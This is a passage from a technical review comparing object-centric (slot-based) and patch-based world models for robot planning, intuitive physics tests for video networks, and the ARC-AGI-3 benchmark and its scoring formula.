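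A world model's errors accumulate whatever it predicts, because each prediction starts from the previous one. If every step adds an error of 1 pixel and enlarges the existing error by 20%, the total is 7.4 pixels after 5 steps and 72 after 15. Contact can make this worse, since a pusher slightly to one side turns the block instead of moving it straight. *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) shows a case in which DINO-WM predicted that a robot would press a button, but when the robot carried out the plan, it moved too far to the right and missed.

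The planner's search adds to the problem, because an action sequence scores well if the model wrongly predicts that it will succeed. Frequent replanning helps because each new picture replaces a chain of predictions. But the theory of factored decision processes shows that the search can be hard even when the object model is accurate.

### Schema Networks

Researchers planned with learned object rules before slots existed. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained a program on the Atari game *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and then tested it on new layouts without further training.

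The program learns rules called schemas. Each one lists conditions, such as a ball touching a brick of a certain colour, that together cause a change or a reward. A schema applies wherever its conditions hold, so it still works if the paddle or the bricks are moved. To plan, the program picks the earliest reward that seems reachable and works backwards to find actions that would produce the conditions for it. It then checks whether it can also avoid penalties.

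The table compares its average scores on four new layouts with those of A3C, a model-free deep network.

| Change to the game | A3C, pixels | A3C, pixels and object data | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle moved up | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Bricks reappear in random places | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

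Object data helped A3C on only two of the layouts, and A3C still scored far below the Schema Network. Most of the Schema Network's advantage therefore came from learning general rules and planning with them. But A3C had only 200,000 frames of training, a thousandth of what the deep Q-network had on *Frostbite*. The Schema Network had half as many frames as A3C, but it benefited from a deterministic game and a vision system that supplied every part of every object without error. Kansky and colleagues named both as limits to overcome.

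### Practising inside the model

EMPA, the theory-based agent, planned while it played. Many later object-based agents use their world model only to train a policy on imagined experience, and then act from the policy alone. They need less real experience this way, but they can't work out a new plan when they get a new goal.

In *SOLD*, Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2024) trained an agent this way on slots. It did better than DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two leading model-based agents without object-based representations, on a range of simulated robot tasks that require reasoning about relations between objects. However, the slot network had an advantage because, as Donninelli and Panizon (2026) note in *GOLeWM*, it had first trained on recordings of random behaviour.

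OC-STORM, the agent in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gets more help identifying objects. A person labels the important objects in a few examples from each game, and a segmentation network then supplies a vector for each object. The researchers compared OC-STORM mainly with STORM, a similar agent without object vectors, in tests that included Atari 100k and boss fights from *Hollow Knight*, a commercial game with much richer graphics. They expected object vectors to help most in such visually complex games. The labels also tell the agent which objects matter. In Rubinstein and colleagues' experiments, identifying those objects remained a problem even with good masks.

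*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that learns from raw pixels with mixture models instead of neural networks. These models explain data as coming from several sources and can add a source when the existing ones don't fit. In simple games with a limit of 10,000 steps, a tenth of the number in Atari 100k, the agent needed less experience to learn than both model-based and model-free deep networks. It learned without labels, but its designers built in assumptions about objects and how they interact. The result is good evidence that such assumptions reduce the experience an agent needs in games that fit them. It is weaker evidence for games like *Hollow Knight*, where finding the objects is much harder.

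Agents can learn to represent objects without labels or a separate training stage. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) trained a slot network together with the agent. They gave the unchanging background its own vector so that the slots could represent everything else. Their agent outperformed leading rival agents in both final performance and sample efficiency, including in three-dimensional scenes seen from its own viewpoint.

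### Slots alone can make planning worse

A fair test of slots against patches should start from the same visual features. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a model called C-JEPA, does this on PushT by giving every world model DINOv2 features.

| World model | Success |
|---|---|
| DINO-WM, patches | 91.3% |
| Slots with DINO-WM's predictor | 60.7% |
| Slots with a joint predictor | 76.0% |
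| C-JEPA: slots, joint predictor and masking | 88.7% |

Replacing patches with slots lowered performance by about 31 percentage points. Predicting the future slots jointly, instead of one frame at a time, recovered half of this loss, and masking recovered most of the rest. During training, C-JEPA hides one object's recent history except for its first state, and the model has to predict the missing states from everything else. For example, if the block's history is hidden, the model can use the pusher's path to infer where the block went.

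Nam and colleagues proved that a model can't reach the lowest possible error on the hidden states if it ignores objects that carry information about them. Training the model to reduce this error therefore encourages it to learn how objects interact, although the researchers acknowledge that an object can carry information about a hidden state without causing it.

C-JEPA's clear advantage was speed. It took 673 seconds to plan 50 attempts, compared with 5,763 for DINO-WM. Its input, which included vectors for the action and the pusher's own position, was 1.02% of the size of DINO-WM's.

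Masking could also improve answers to questions about videos of colliding shapes, depending on which network produced the slots. On questions about what would have happened otherwise, hiding four of the seven slots raised accuracy from 47.7% to 68.8% with a network called VideoSAUR. With another network, the same amount of masking lowered accuracy from 41.1% to 34.1%.

### Better slots, better plans

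VideoSAUR's slots are poor on PushT because they split objects into pieces and mix them with the background. Nazirjonov and colleagues therefore asked whether C-JEPA's extra components were making up for bad slots.

They first tested whether slot quality matters. They saved a better slot network, SlotContrast, at several stages of its training, and trained a world model on the slots from each stage, keeping the planner and the world model's design the same. Success on PushT rose with the accuracy of the slots' object masks, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.94 for two standard measures of accuracy. The gains levelled off once the slots separated the objects well.

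This is strong evidence that poor slots limit planning. Clean masks may not be the only cause of better planning, though, because slots may also come to contain more accurate information about position and angle as the slot network trains.

The second test varied masking and whether the model also received the pusher's own position as numbers. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Slots | Pusher's position given | No masking | One slot masked | Two slots masked |
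|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |

Good slots alone gave a success rate of 84.7%, while the full C-JEPA recipe, with VideoSAUR slots, the pusher's position and masking, gave 85.3%. Each rate comes from 150 attempts, so they differ by one success. Masking helped only when the slots were poor and the model received the pusher's position. Without that position, masking seriously hurt performance. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that the masked model used the pusher's position as a shortcut instead of learning from visual information about the objects.

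Some of SlotContrast's 10-point lead over plain VideoSAUR could come from better features rather than better separation of objects. SlotContrast used features from DINOv3, a newer network than the DINOv2 used in the original C-JEPA. The first test doesn't have this problem, because it used the same features at every stage.

Slot quality mattered less in the other test environment, where a robot arm moves a cube. Planning success levelled off early there. The mask scores mainly reflect how well the slots capture the large arm, but the task depends on the small cube.

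### New colours and new shapes

If representing objects separately helps a model generalise, a slot-based planner should perform better when the scene changes after training. To test this, Nazirjonov and colleagues compared their planner with DINO-WM and LeWM. LeWM, from *LeWorldModel* (2026), learns from pixels without pretraining and represents the whole scene as one vector. They changed one feature of the scene at a time, such as the colour of the block, the size of the pusher or the background.

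When objects in PushT changed colour, the slot-based planner kept the highest success rate, while DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour hurt all three, especially LeWM. In the cube environment, the slot-based planner and DINO-WM stayed close to their original success rates, but a new background colour or camera angle reduced LeWM's almost to that of random actions.

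DINO-WM has no slots but was nearly as robust as the slot-based planner, so slots can't explain its robustness. Both use pretrained features, which change little when a block turns from grey to red. Slots may add some robustness on PushT, but the pretrained features seem to matter more. This comparison didn't include a slot-based model without pretrained features, which would help separate the two causes.

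Every model failed when the block or pusher changed shape. A square block turns differently from a T when pushed at a corner, and the models had been trained only on a round pusher and a T. A slot can represent that there is one block and where it is, but the model still has to learn how shape affects contact, and it can't learn that from a single shape.

### A smaller state and a good first guess

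Slot-MPC tests slots without a large pretrained vision network. Its slot network and world model learn from 9,000 recordings of random behaviour in each environment. A separate policy learns from expert demonstrations, 200 for the two simpler robot tasks and 1,800 for the two harder ones.

The policy proposes a sequence of actions, and the planner improves it by calculating how a small change to each action would change the score J:

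a ← a − η∇J

The step size η is small, and the planner makes only three such adjustments. The table shows success rates over 50 attempts, so each success adds two percentage points.

| Method | Press a button | Pull a lever | Stack two blocks | Put a nut on a peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC | 64 | 52 | 42 | 22 |
| One vector instead of slots | 62 | 48 | 20 | 4 |
| Policy without planning | 64 | 52 | 36 | 18 |
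| Planning without the policy | 32 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Random sampling instead of gradients | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DreamerV3 | 64 | 56 | 30 | 0 |
| DINO-WM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison with a single vector supports building in object structure. Slots made almost no difference on the two easier tasks but added 22 and 18 points on the harder ones, which involve two separate objects. Planning added only three and two successes in 50 attempts on the harder tasks, and none on the easier ones. Most of the performance came from the expert demonstrations.

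The planning method explains much of the gap between Slot-MPC and DINO-WM, so DINO-WM's scores of zero are not decisive evidence against patches. DINO-WM plans by sampling and had no expert policy to start from. Slot-MPC did about as badly when it planned by sampling, even with help from its policy. DINO-WM did better when the goal was only 25 steps away, reaching 56% on the button task, but this fell to 28% at 50 steps, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

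Slot-MPC's state is about 99% smaller than DINO-WM's. On the simpler tasks, Slot-MPC took 0.42 seconds to plan a step, compared with 144 seconds for DINO-WM. Slot-MPC took 4.2 seconds when it planned by sampling instead of with gradients, so using gradients made it ten times faster. The remaining 34-fold difference from DINO-WM is due to the smaller state and probably also to the number of plans each method tries, since Slot-MPC sampled only 64 sequences in each of five rounds.

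### Learning objects and dynamics together

Donninelli and Panizon's model, GOLeWM, comes closest to isolating the effect of object structure. It learns its slots and their dynamics together from pixels, with no labels, pretraining or image reconstruction. It also combines the slots into one vector for the whole scene and predicts how that vector will change, so the same trained model can plan with either the slots or the scene vector.

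| Planner | Two rooms | Robot arm pose | PushT | Cube | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, one vector | 84.3 | 82.7 | 84.7 | 67.3 | 79.8 |
| DINO-WM, patches | 100.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 | 84.8 |
| GOLeWM, one vector | 89.8 | 83.0 | 88.1 | 71.3 | 83.1 |
| GOLeWM, slots | 99.8 | 83.6 | 96.1 | 92.0 | 92.9 |

In GOLeWM, planning with slots instead of the single vector raised average success by almost 10 points, with the same images, training and search settings. However, the two versions use separate predictors, so the slots may not account for the whole gain.

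Part of the gain may come from a better measure of distance to the goal. In the PushT model that Donninelli and Panizon examined, the two slots that followed the pusher and the block accounted for 96% of the variation in the slots, and the background slot hardly varied. The score J therefore mostly measured how far the pusher and the block were from their goal positions. The whole-scene vector spread its variation much more evenly because its training required this.

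That requirement prevents collapse, in which the network gives every picture the same vector, which makes every prediction trivially correct. When Donninelli and Panizon removed it, success on PushT fell from 98.3% to 1.3%. When they kept it but removed the prediction of the whole-scene vector, success fell to 56.0%. Predicting the whole scene therefore helped the model learn useful slots, even though the planner used only the slots. Each version was trained only once, but the drops are too large to dismiss easily.

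Removing the part of training that keeps each slot on the same kind of content made the masks overlap more, but success stayed at 97.0%. This fits Nazirjonov and colleagues' finding that cleaner slots stop helping beyond a certain point. Even the pusher's slot contained much information about the block's position.

The comparison with DINO-WM is less secure, because Donninelli and Panizon took the rivals' scores from published tables. DINO-WM's 74.0% on PushT is for a version that doesn't receive the pusher's position, whereas DINO-WM reached 91.3% in Nam and colleagues' experiment. Spieler and colleagues also found that DINO-WM did much worse without such information. GOLeWM's result without it is an achievement, but its lead over the patch-based DINO-WM would probably shrink if both models had it.

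### Tree search over slots

EfficientZero plans with tree search, which builds imagined futures one action at a time and explores the promising ones more. If the search tries three first actions 30, 15 and 5 times, the agent can treat them as 60%, 30% and 10% likely to be best. The agent trains its policy to match these probabilities, so the next search starts from a better guess.

Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) added slots to this method in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*. They replaced EfficientZero V2's image network with a pretrained slot network and its other networks with graph networks, and kept nearly all its settings. The new agent, ObjectZero, did better than several other object-based agents. It performed only about as well as EfficientZero V2, which has no slots, when a robot finger had to touch the right object and when an arm had to lift a block.

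A later agent, COMET, had more success. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues tested it on eight tasks, using 500,000 to 2 million steps for each, in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026). COMET gives every slot a relevance score between 0 and 1 so its policy can focus on the objects that matter. Early in training, its average score was higher than that of every rival, including UniZero, a tree-search agent that represents the scene as one vector. COMET learned fastest and finished highest on the two tasks from Yoon and colleagues' benchmark that require comparing every object with the others.

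It had no such advantage in a shooting game where most of the objects mattered, and it did not perform best at lifting a block. The slot network sometimes merged the block with the background, leaving the search without a separate object to plan around. The step counts also exclude the slot networks' earlier training on 300,000 to a million images.

### Too few objects to test the main idea

Smaller states explain much of the reported gain in speed, and pretrained features explain most of the resistance to new colours. Object structure itself seems to raise success compared with a single-vector state, as in GOLeWM and on Slot-MPC's harder tasks. The evidence that it raises success compared with patches with good features is weak, and its more reliable advantage over them is that planning takes less computation.

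The test scenes may understate how much object-based models help with planning. A rule for how objects interact helps most when it can be reused across many pairs of objects, but PushT has only one pair, a pusher and a block. Haramati and colleagues' agent coped with more objects than it had trained on, but it used a policy rather than planning with a world model. None of the 2026 comparisons of slots with patches tests whether a planner can do the same.

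The scenes are also easy in ways that favour slots. GOLeWM uses a number of slots chosen for each task, and its goals come from recorded attempts, so they are always reachable. Its planner assumes that each slot shows the same thing in the current picture and the goal picture. This could fail if objects hid one another or if their number changed. In Nazirjonov and colleagues' cube task, only the cube's final position counts, so random actions succeed 48% of the time.

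## Networks that learn about objects without built-in structure

DINO-WM matched or beat slot-based planners in several tests, although its features come from a network with no built-in object structure. If general networks can learn about objects without that structure, designers may not need to build it in.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for leaving out built-in ideas about objects comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power work best in the long run, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Programs that used search and self-play had similar success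 at Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

According to Sutton, researchers repeatedly build in what they know, which helps at first, but progress then stalls and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning. He argues that designers should build in only the methods for discovering objects, space, other agents and symmetries, rather than the concepts themselves, because the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex".

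Sutton therefore expects built-in assumptions about objects to help in the short term, so results like DOORMAX's are consistent with his argument. Evidence against it would have to show that the advantage lasts as data and computation grow.

Successful networks without built-in object structure still have biases, but these are much more general than a slot for each object. Sutton notes that vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, and a transformer is designed to relate the items in its input to one another. Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate them, have since become leading image models without most of convolution's assumptions. Every learner needs some bias, but these examples don't show that it needs one about objects.

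A stronger reply is that cheaper computation doesn't remove a shortage of data. A Go program can generate endless experience by playing against itself, but a robot has to move real things in real time. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) notes that video with sound is abundant, but that little of it comes with a record of actions. Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video, but its designers used less than 62 hours of robot video to teach it the effects of actions. If video alone can teach a network about objects, the network may get around the shortage by learning how things move from ordinary video, so that it needs only a little action data.

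### PLATO's object codes

Two experiments tested whether networks learn about objects from video, with seemingly opposite results. Both adapted the violation-of-expectation tests that psychologists use with infants, but measured a network's prediction error instead of how long an infant looks.

*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) presents a network called PLATO. The simulator gives PLATO a mask for each object in every frame and tracks each object from frame to frame. One part of PLATO compresses each of up to eight objects into a code of 16 numbers. Another part predicts each object's next code from the earlier codes and the object's interactions with the other objects.

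PLATO trained on 300,000 short computer-generated videos of objects that rolled, collided, fell, or disappeared behind a curtain or into a container. None of these videos showed the events used in the tests. The tests covered five concepts with 5,000 sets of four videos each. The continuity test, for example, was based on the infant experiment in which a toy passes from behind one screen to behind another without appearing in the gap between them.

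Piloto and colleagues made each impossible video by joining the start of one possible video to the end of another at a frame they shared. Every pair of neighbouring frames in the impossible videos therefore also occurs in the possible ones, so a network can't pass by noticing a sudden jump. It passes if its total error is higher for the two impossible videos than for the two possible ones. Random guessing would pass half the time.

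The comparison network had the same design but represented the whole scene with a single vector of 128 numbers, the same total as PLATO's eight codes combined. The table shows average accuracy in percent over five training runs.

| Concept | PLATO | One vector for the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89.1 | 71 |
| Objects keep their direction unless something changes it | 72.7 | 69 |
| Objects persist when hidden | 67.8 | 51 |
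| Solidity | 71.9 | 50 |
| Objects keep properties such as shape | 65.6 | 49.3 |

The single-vector network had about 4 million more weights in its predictor, so it didn't fail for lack of size. Its results on the first two concepts varied widely between runs, so the small difference in the second row means little.

PLATO also did well on another group's videos of unfamiliar shapes. Without further training, it scored 97% and 79% on two versions of Baillargeon's drawbridge test.

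These results are good evidence for object structure and object data together, but they don't show how much each contributes, because only PLATO received the masks and the tracking. Masks alone weren't enough, since PLATO failed the tests before its predictor had trained. Piloto and colleagues suggest that object codes help by stopping the network from fitting its training videos too closely. In preliminary work, the gap between the two kinds of network was considerably smaller when the training videos resembled the tests, so the prior seems to have helped mainly with transfer.

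### V-JEPA's predictions

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, which has no slots, masks or object tracking. In training, it sees a video with large blocks hidden and predicts the features of the hidden parts instead of their pixels. It learns by reducing the error

‖p(f(visible part)) − f̄(hidden part)‖₁

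Here f is a network that turns video into features, and p predicts the missing features. The target features come from f̄, a copy of f whose weights slowly follow those of f. Because V-JEPA learns its features and its predictions together, it can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact pattern of ripples on water. In the tests, it is given the first frames of a clip and predicts the features of the next ones, and its prediction error is the measure of surprise.

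The main model trained on about 2 million videos of everyday activities, hand movements and tutorials, with the tutorials alone lasting about 15 years. It was shown possible and impossible versions of the same scene, and its error was larger for the impossible version in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A network that predicted pixels did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two multimodal language models of the time that were asked directly which video was impossible.

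A smaller V-JEPA did best on properties of single objects and simple support. On GRASP, it recognised objects that stayed up without support in 98% of pairs, while untrained networks did so in 58%. It was no better than untrained networks at solidity or collisions, which depend on how objects affect each other. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a network can acquire intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge.

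### A shortcut in the videos

In November 2026, Villar-Corrales and colleagues found a serious flaw in IntPhys, the test on which V-JEPA had scored 98%. The makers of IntPhys had also joined parts of different videos, but each video had its own faint rendering noise. At the join, the noise changes by 1 or 2 brightness levels out of 255, too little for a person to see but enough for a network to detect.

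Villar-Corrales and colleagues showed how much this matters with a simple program that finds the first frame where two paired clips differ, then picks the clip whose still background changes more. The program has no model of objects or motion, but it identified the impossible clip in 99.8% of 6,480 pairs. They then repaired the videos by making the noise continuous. The table shows accuracy in percent for three models without object slots. AVJ-WM is their own world model, trained on about 100,000 hours of video, most of it with sound.

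| Model | Original IntPhys | Repaired IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (the "huge" version) | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 92.4 | 64.6 |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4 | 70.8 |

The original V-JEPA wasn't tested on the repaired videos, so its score on them is unknown, but its 98% score is no longer good evidence that it understands physics. PLATO's tests don't have this weakness because their possible and impossible videos contain the same pairs of neighbouring frames.

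Scores of 65% to 71% are still well above chance, so these networks learned something about objects from video. AVJ-WM did best on continuity, at 82%, and worst on whether objects keep their shape, at 64%.

V-JEPA's result on GRASP is also less reliable than it looked. For each property, Garrido and colleagues chose whichever amount of video before each prediction gave the best score. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports that the original V-JEPA's accuracy is only 50.7% when this amount is the same for all properties.

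### A harder test

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,416 realistic videos that test permanence, solidity, continuity and whether objects keep their properties. In every scene, something hides the crucial event, or the camera turns away from it. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. It should change course if a brick obstacle is in the way and roll straight on otherwise. Both movements appear in possible and impossible videos, so the ball's movement alone doesn't show whether a video is possible.

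People judged 96.4% of the IntPhys 2 videos correctly. In 2025, the best video predictor, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, and the best multimodal language model scored 55.6%. The gap between the two kinds of model has since grown much wider. Every video predictor that Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested scored between 47% and 54% on the main set of 506 pairs, no better than guessing. More training raised AVJ-WM's score on the repaired IntPhys from 67% to 71%, but hardly changed its score on IntPhys 2.

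General-purpose multimodal models did much better, although they had to judge each video without seeing its partner. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 77.4%, and Google's Gemini-4 Argon scored 74.6%. These scores come from a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which tests models directly on the same tasks, as CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also covers GPT-6 Astra, as a player of unfamiliar games.

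This is the best evidence so far that general training can produce usable knowledge of hidden objects in realistic scenes. But the scores don't show where that knowledge came from. A model that can describe a video in words might be relying on text about solid objects in its training data, without having learned about them from images. The models also still score about 20 points below people.

### What a prediction error measures

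Video predictors may encode information that their prediction errors don't reveal. Researchers can check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read particular information from a network's internal features. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) trained probes to separate possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2. The probes reached 58% with V-JEPA 2's features and 49% with those of a network that had learned to reconstruct pixels.

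Other probes give different figures. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found scores between 55% and 68% for every network it tested, including ones that generate video. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2's score rose from 41% with the simplest probe to 78% with one that could weigh information from different moments. All the scores in that paper are multiples of 1/51, which suggests a very small test set. The networks probably encode some information about physics, but these studies differ on how much.

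Hristov and colleagues also showed that a high prediction error can have little to do with physics. In their videos, a ball falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, then stops or keeps falling. Stopping is physically possible only on the platform. In both cases, V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, so its error depended on how the ball moved, not on whether the movement was possible. Using a single error cut-off to identify impossible clips, the method wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible ones.

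Infant researchers face the same problem when a striking movement makes infants look longer. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) offers a partial remedy by measuring the error only where and when the violation is visible. In simple scenes, a model's error can rise because of the violation itself. *LeWorldModel* reports that error rose consistently when an object suddenly jumped to another place.

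### Which patches belong together

Physics tests require a network to recognise objects and predict what they will do. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) looked only at recognition, asking whether a vision transformer's features show when two patches of a photograph belong to the same object.

Their best probe computes

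P(same object) = σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b)

Here x and y are the features of the two patches, W₁, W₂ and b are learned, and σ turns any number into a probability. The probe multiplies the features of one patch by those of the other. Suppose a patch of a key has the features (1, 0) and a patch of a door has (0, 1). Multiplying the corresponding features and adding the products gives 1 for two key patches, 1 for two door patches and 0 for one of each. A probe that scores each patch separately and adds the scores can't rate both matching pairs above the mixed pair, because the mixed pair always gets the average of the other two scores.

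The probe was right for 90.2% of pairs of patches when it used features from the large version of DINOv2. Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6%, since most pairs come from different objects. The table compares four transformers of the same size that learned in different ways.

| How the network trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DINOv2: match the features of different views of an image | 90.2% |
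| Name the main object in an image | 84.2% |
| CLIP: match images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE: fill in missing pixels | 76.3% |

All four had the same kind of architecture, so a transformer doesn't automatically learn to group patches into objects. The training objective seems to matter a great deal, as it did for DINOSAUR, although the training data also differed.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this information. In the middle layers, patches attended somewhat more to others that the probe assigned to the same object, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.20. The researchers then took the part of each patch's features that the probe relied on and shuffled it among the patches. This lowered a newly trained classifier's overlap score for outlining individual objects from 35.1% to 28.2% and raised DINOv2's own training error from 0.618 to 0.675.

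This suggests that the network uses the information. However, the shuffled part may also have contained other features, and Li and colleagues say they haven't shown that object grouping improves performance on other tasks.

The grouping is also less complete than a person's. In a picture of several red cars, the network separated the cars in its middle layers but increasingly grouped them together in later layers. Singal (2026) found in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* that the signal weakens as two patches of the same object get farther apart, and is weaker for large objects. The signal also separates two objects of the same class less reliably than objects of different classes. DINOSAUR's slots had a similar weakness. Still photographs can't show whether a network keeps track of each object over time.

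The middle layers may matter for motion too. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that V-JEPA 2's middle layers gave the best results on IntPhys, a physics test, and suggests that the network may connect velocity with the right object in those layers. But the noise at the joins in IntPhys may have affected the result.

### A child's view and a chick's view

Large networks learn from far more images than any animal sees. To compare networks with animals more fairly, researchers have trained networks on video from cameras worn on children's heads. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023) describes general networks that learned broadly useful visual features, without labels, from individual children's recordings. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) reports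 that networks trained on video learned more accurate and robust representations of objects than networks trained on still images from the same recordings.

A network can learn useful visual features without learning physics. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing.

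Su and colleagues suggest that a network may need to know what the child was doing as well as what the child saw, since children learn by moving and handling things. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because every model scored too close to chance to show which training data are better. V-JEPA 2, trained on 1.73 million hours of video, scored 52%, and a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%.

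The recordings also cover a small part of each child's experience. A child awake for 12 hours a day has about 9,500 waking hours between 6 and 32 months, but the cameras recorded only 137 to 194 hours for each child. The recordings don't include the first six months, when infants already pass several tests with hidden objects.

Researchers can compare networks with animals more closely by using chicks raised in controlled environments. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) simulated what a chick sees as it moves around its chamber, trained vision transformers on these images, and tested them on the objects the chicks had seen. Like the chicks, the transformers learned to recognise an object from new angles.

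A general network can therefore learn this skill from a very limited visual world. But the researchers tested the transformers by training a classifier on labelled test images, whereas the chicks approached the object they recognised. The experiment also didn't test object permanence. A network trained only on the teleporting objects would probably learn to expect teleportation, but the chicks didn't.

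### The cost of learning about objects

Networks can learn at least some object knowledge without built-in object structure, as DINOv2's grouping of patches shows. Whether learning this knowledge is as efficient as building it in depends on which resources are counted.

Garrido and colleagues reported that 128 hours of tutorial videos were enough for V-JEPA to score above 70% on every property in IntPhys. A baby has been awake for roughly 1,000 hours by four months. But the model processed each hour of video about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of viewing, so training still took a great deal of computation. The result also comes from the flawed version of IntPhys, so it may show only that 128 hours are enough to learn to notice a change in noise.

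PLATO's predictor needed only 50,000 videos to reach an average accuracy of 75%. Piloto and colleagues equate this with 28 hours of visual experience, but they also equate the full set of 300,000 videos with about 52 days, which would make 50,000 videos nearly nine days. The conversion presumably depends on how long each 15-frame video is supposed to last. Neither estimate includes training to find and track the objects, because the simulator did both. With real video, a segmenter would have to do this, and it would need its own training.

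Engineers can reuse a pretrained network, so the training required per task may be small even if the network needs 1,000 times as much video as an infant. Reuse favours general networks when many tasks share the same kind of video. It helps less when a robot has to learn from its own actions, because those data are scarce and may apply only to that robot.

The fairest test would train a network with object structure and one without it on the same videos, account for the effort of producing any masks, and increase the amount of data until one of them stopped improving. The comparison between PLATO and a single-vector model comes closest, but Piloto and colleagues varied the amount of training data only for PLATO, so their results don't show whether the single-vector model would catch up with more video, as Sutton's argument implies.

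## General-purpose models on ARC-AGI-3

The largest general-purpose models have trained on far more data than any of these experiments used, so their results on unfamiliar games show how much a learner can achieve through general training. Botos and colleagues gave reasoning models a list of objects when testing them on such games, but on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark a model gets only a grid of colours and has to find the objects itself. The best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 100% between March and November 2026.

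### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing moves between turns, and nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Language models receive the grid as text.

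The designers limited the games to a short list of core knowledge priors. Players may need to know that objects hold together, persist, move, collide and hide one another, and that some objects pursue goals. They may also need basic geometry, such as symmetry or the difference between inside and outside, and simple physics, such as gravity and bouncing. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games therefore lack the familiar meanings that helped the players in Dubey and colleagues' study, but players still benefit from expecting objects.

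The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic moves. Later levels combine what the player learned earlier, so they test compositional generalisation. The designers also checked that the games differed. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of separate programs for each game.

The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 back. It uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models over the internet and reserves 55 fully private ones for its annual competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and have few rules in common with them, so a score on the public games is weak evidence of how well a model would do on the private ones.

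Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that, for each game, some people can solve it. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games.

### Scoring a level

The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline. For one level, it is

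S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the baseline. To find h, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the upper median, which is third place out of four or five. If h is 20 and the agent takes 40 actions, it scores (20/40)² = 0.25, or 25%. If it takes 25 actions, it scores 64%. Squaring the ratio makes trial and error expensive, while the cap of 1.15 limits the effect of a lucky shortcut. (The paper gives 115% as the maximum for a level, but the printed formula squares the cap, which would allow 132%.)

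Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 a weight of 5, for a total of 15. An agent that completes the first four levels with twice the baseline number of actions scores

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × 0.25 / 15 = 0.167

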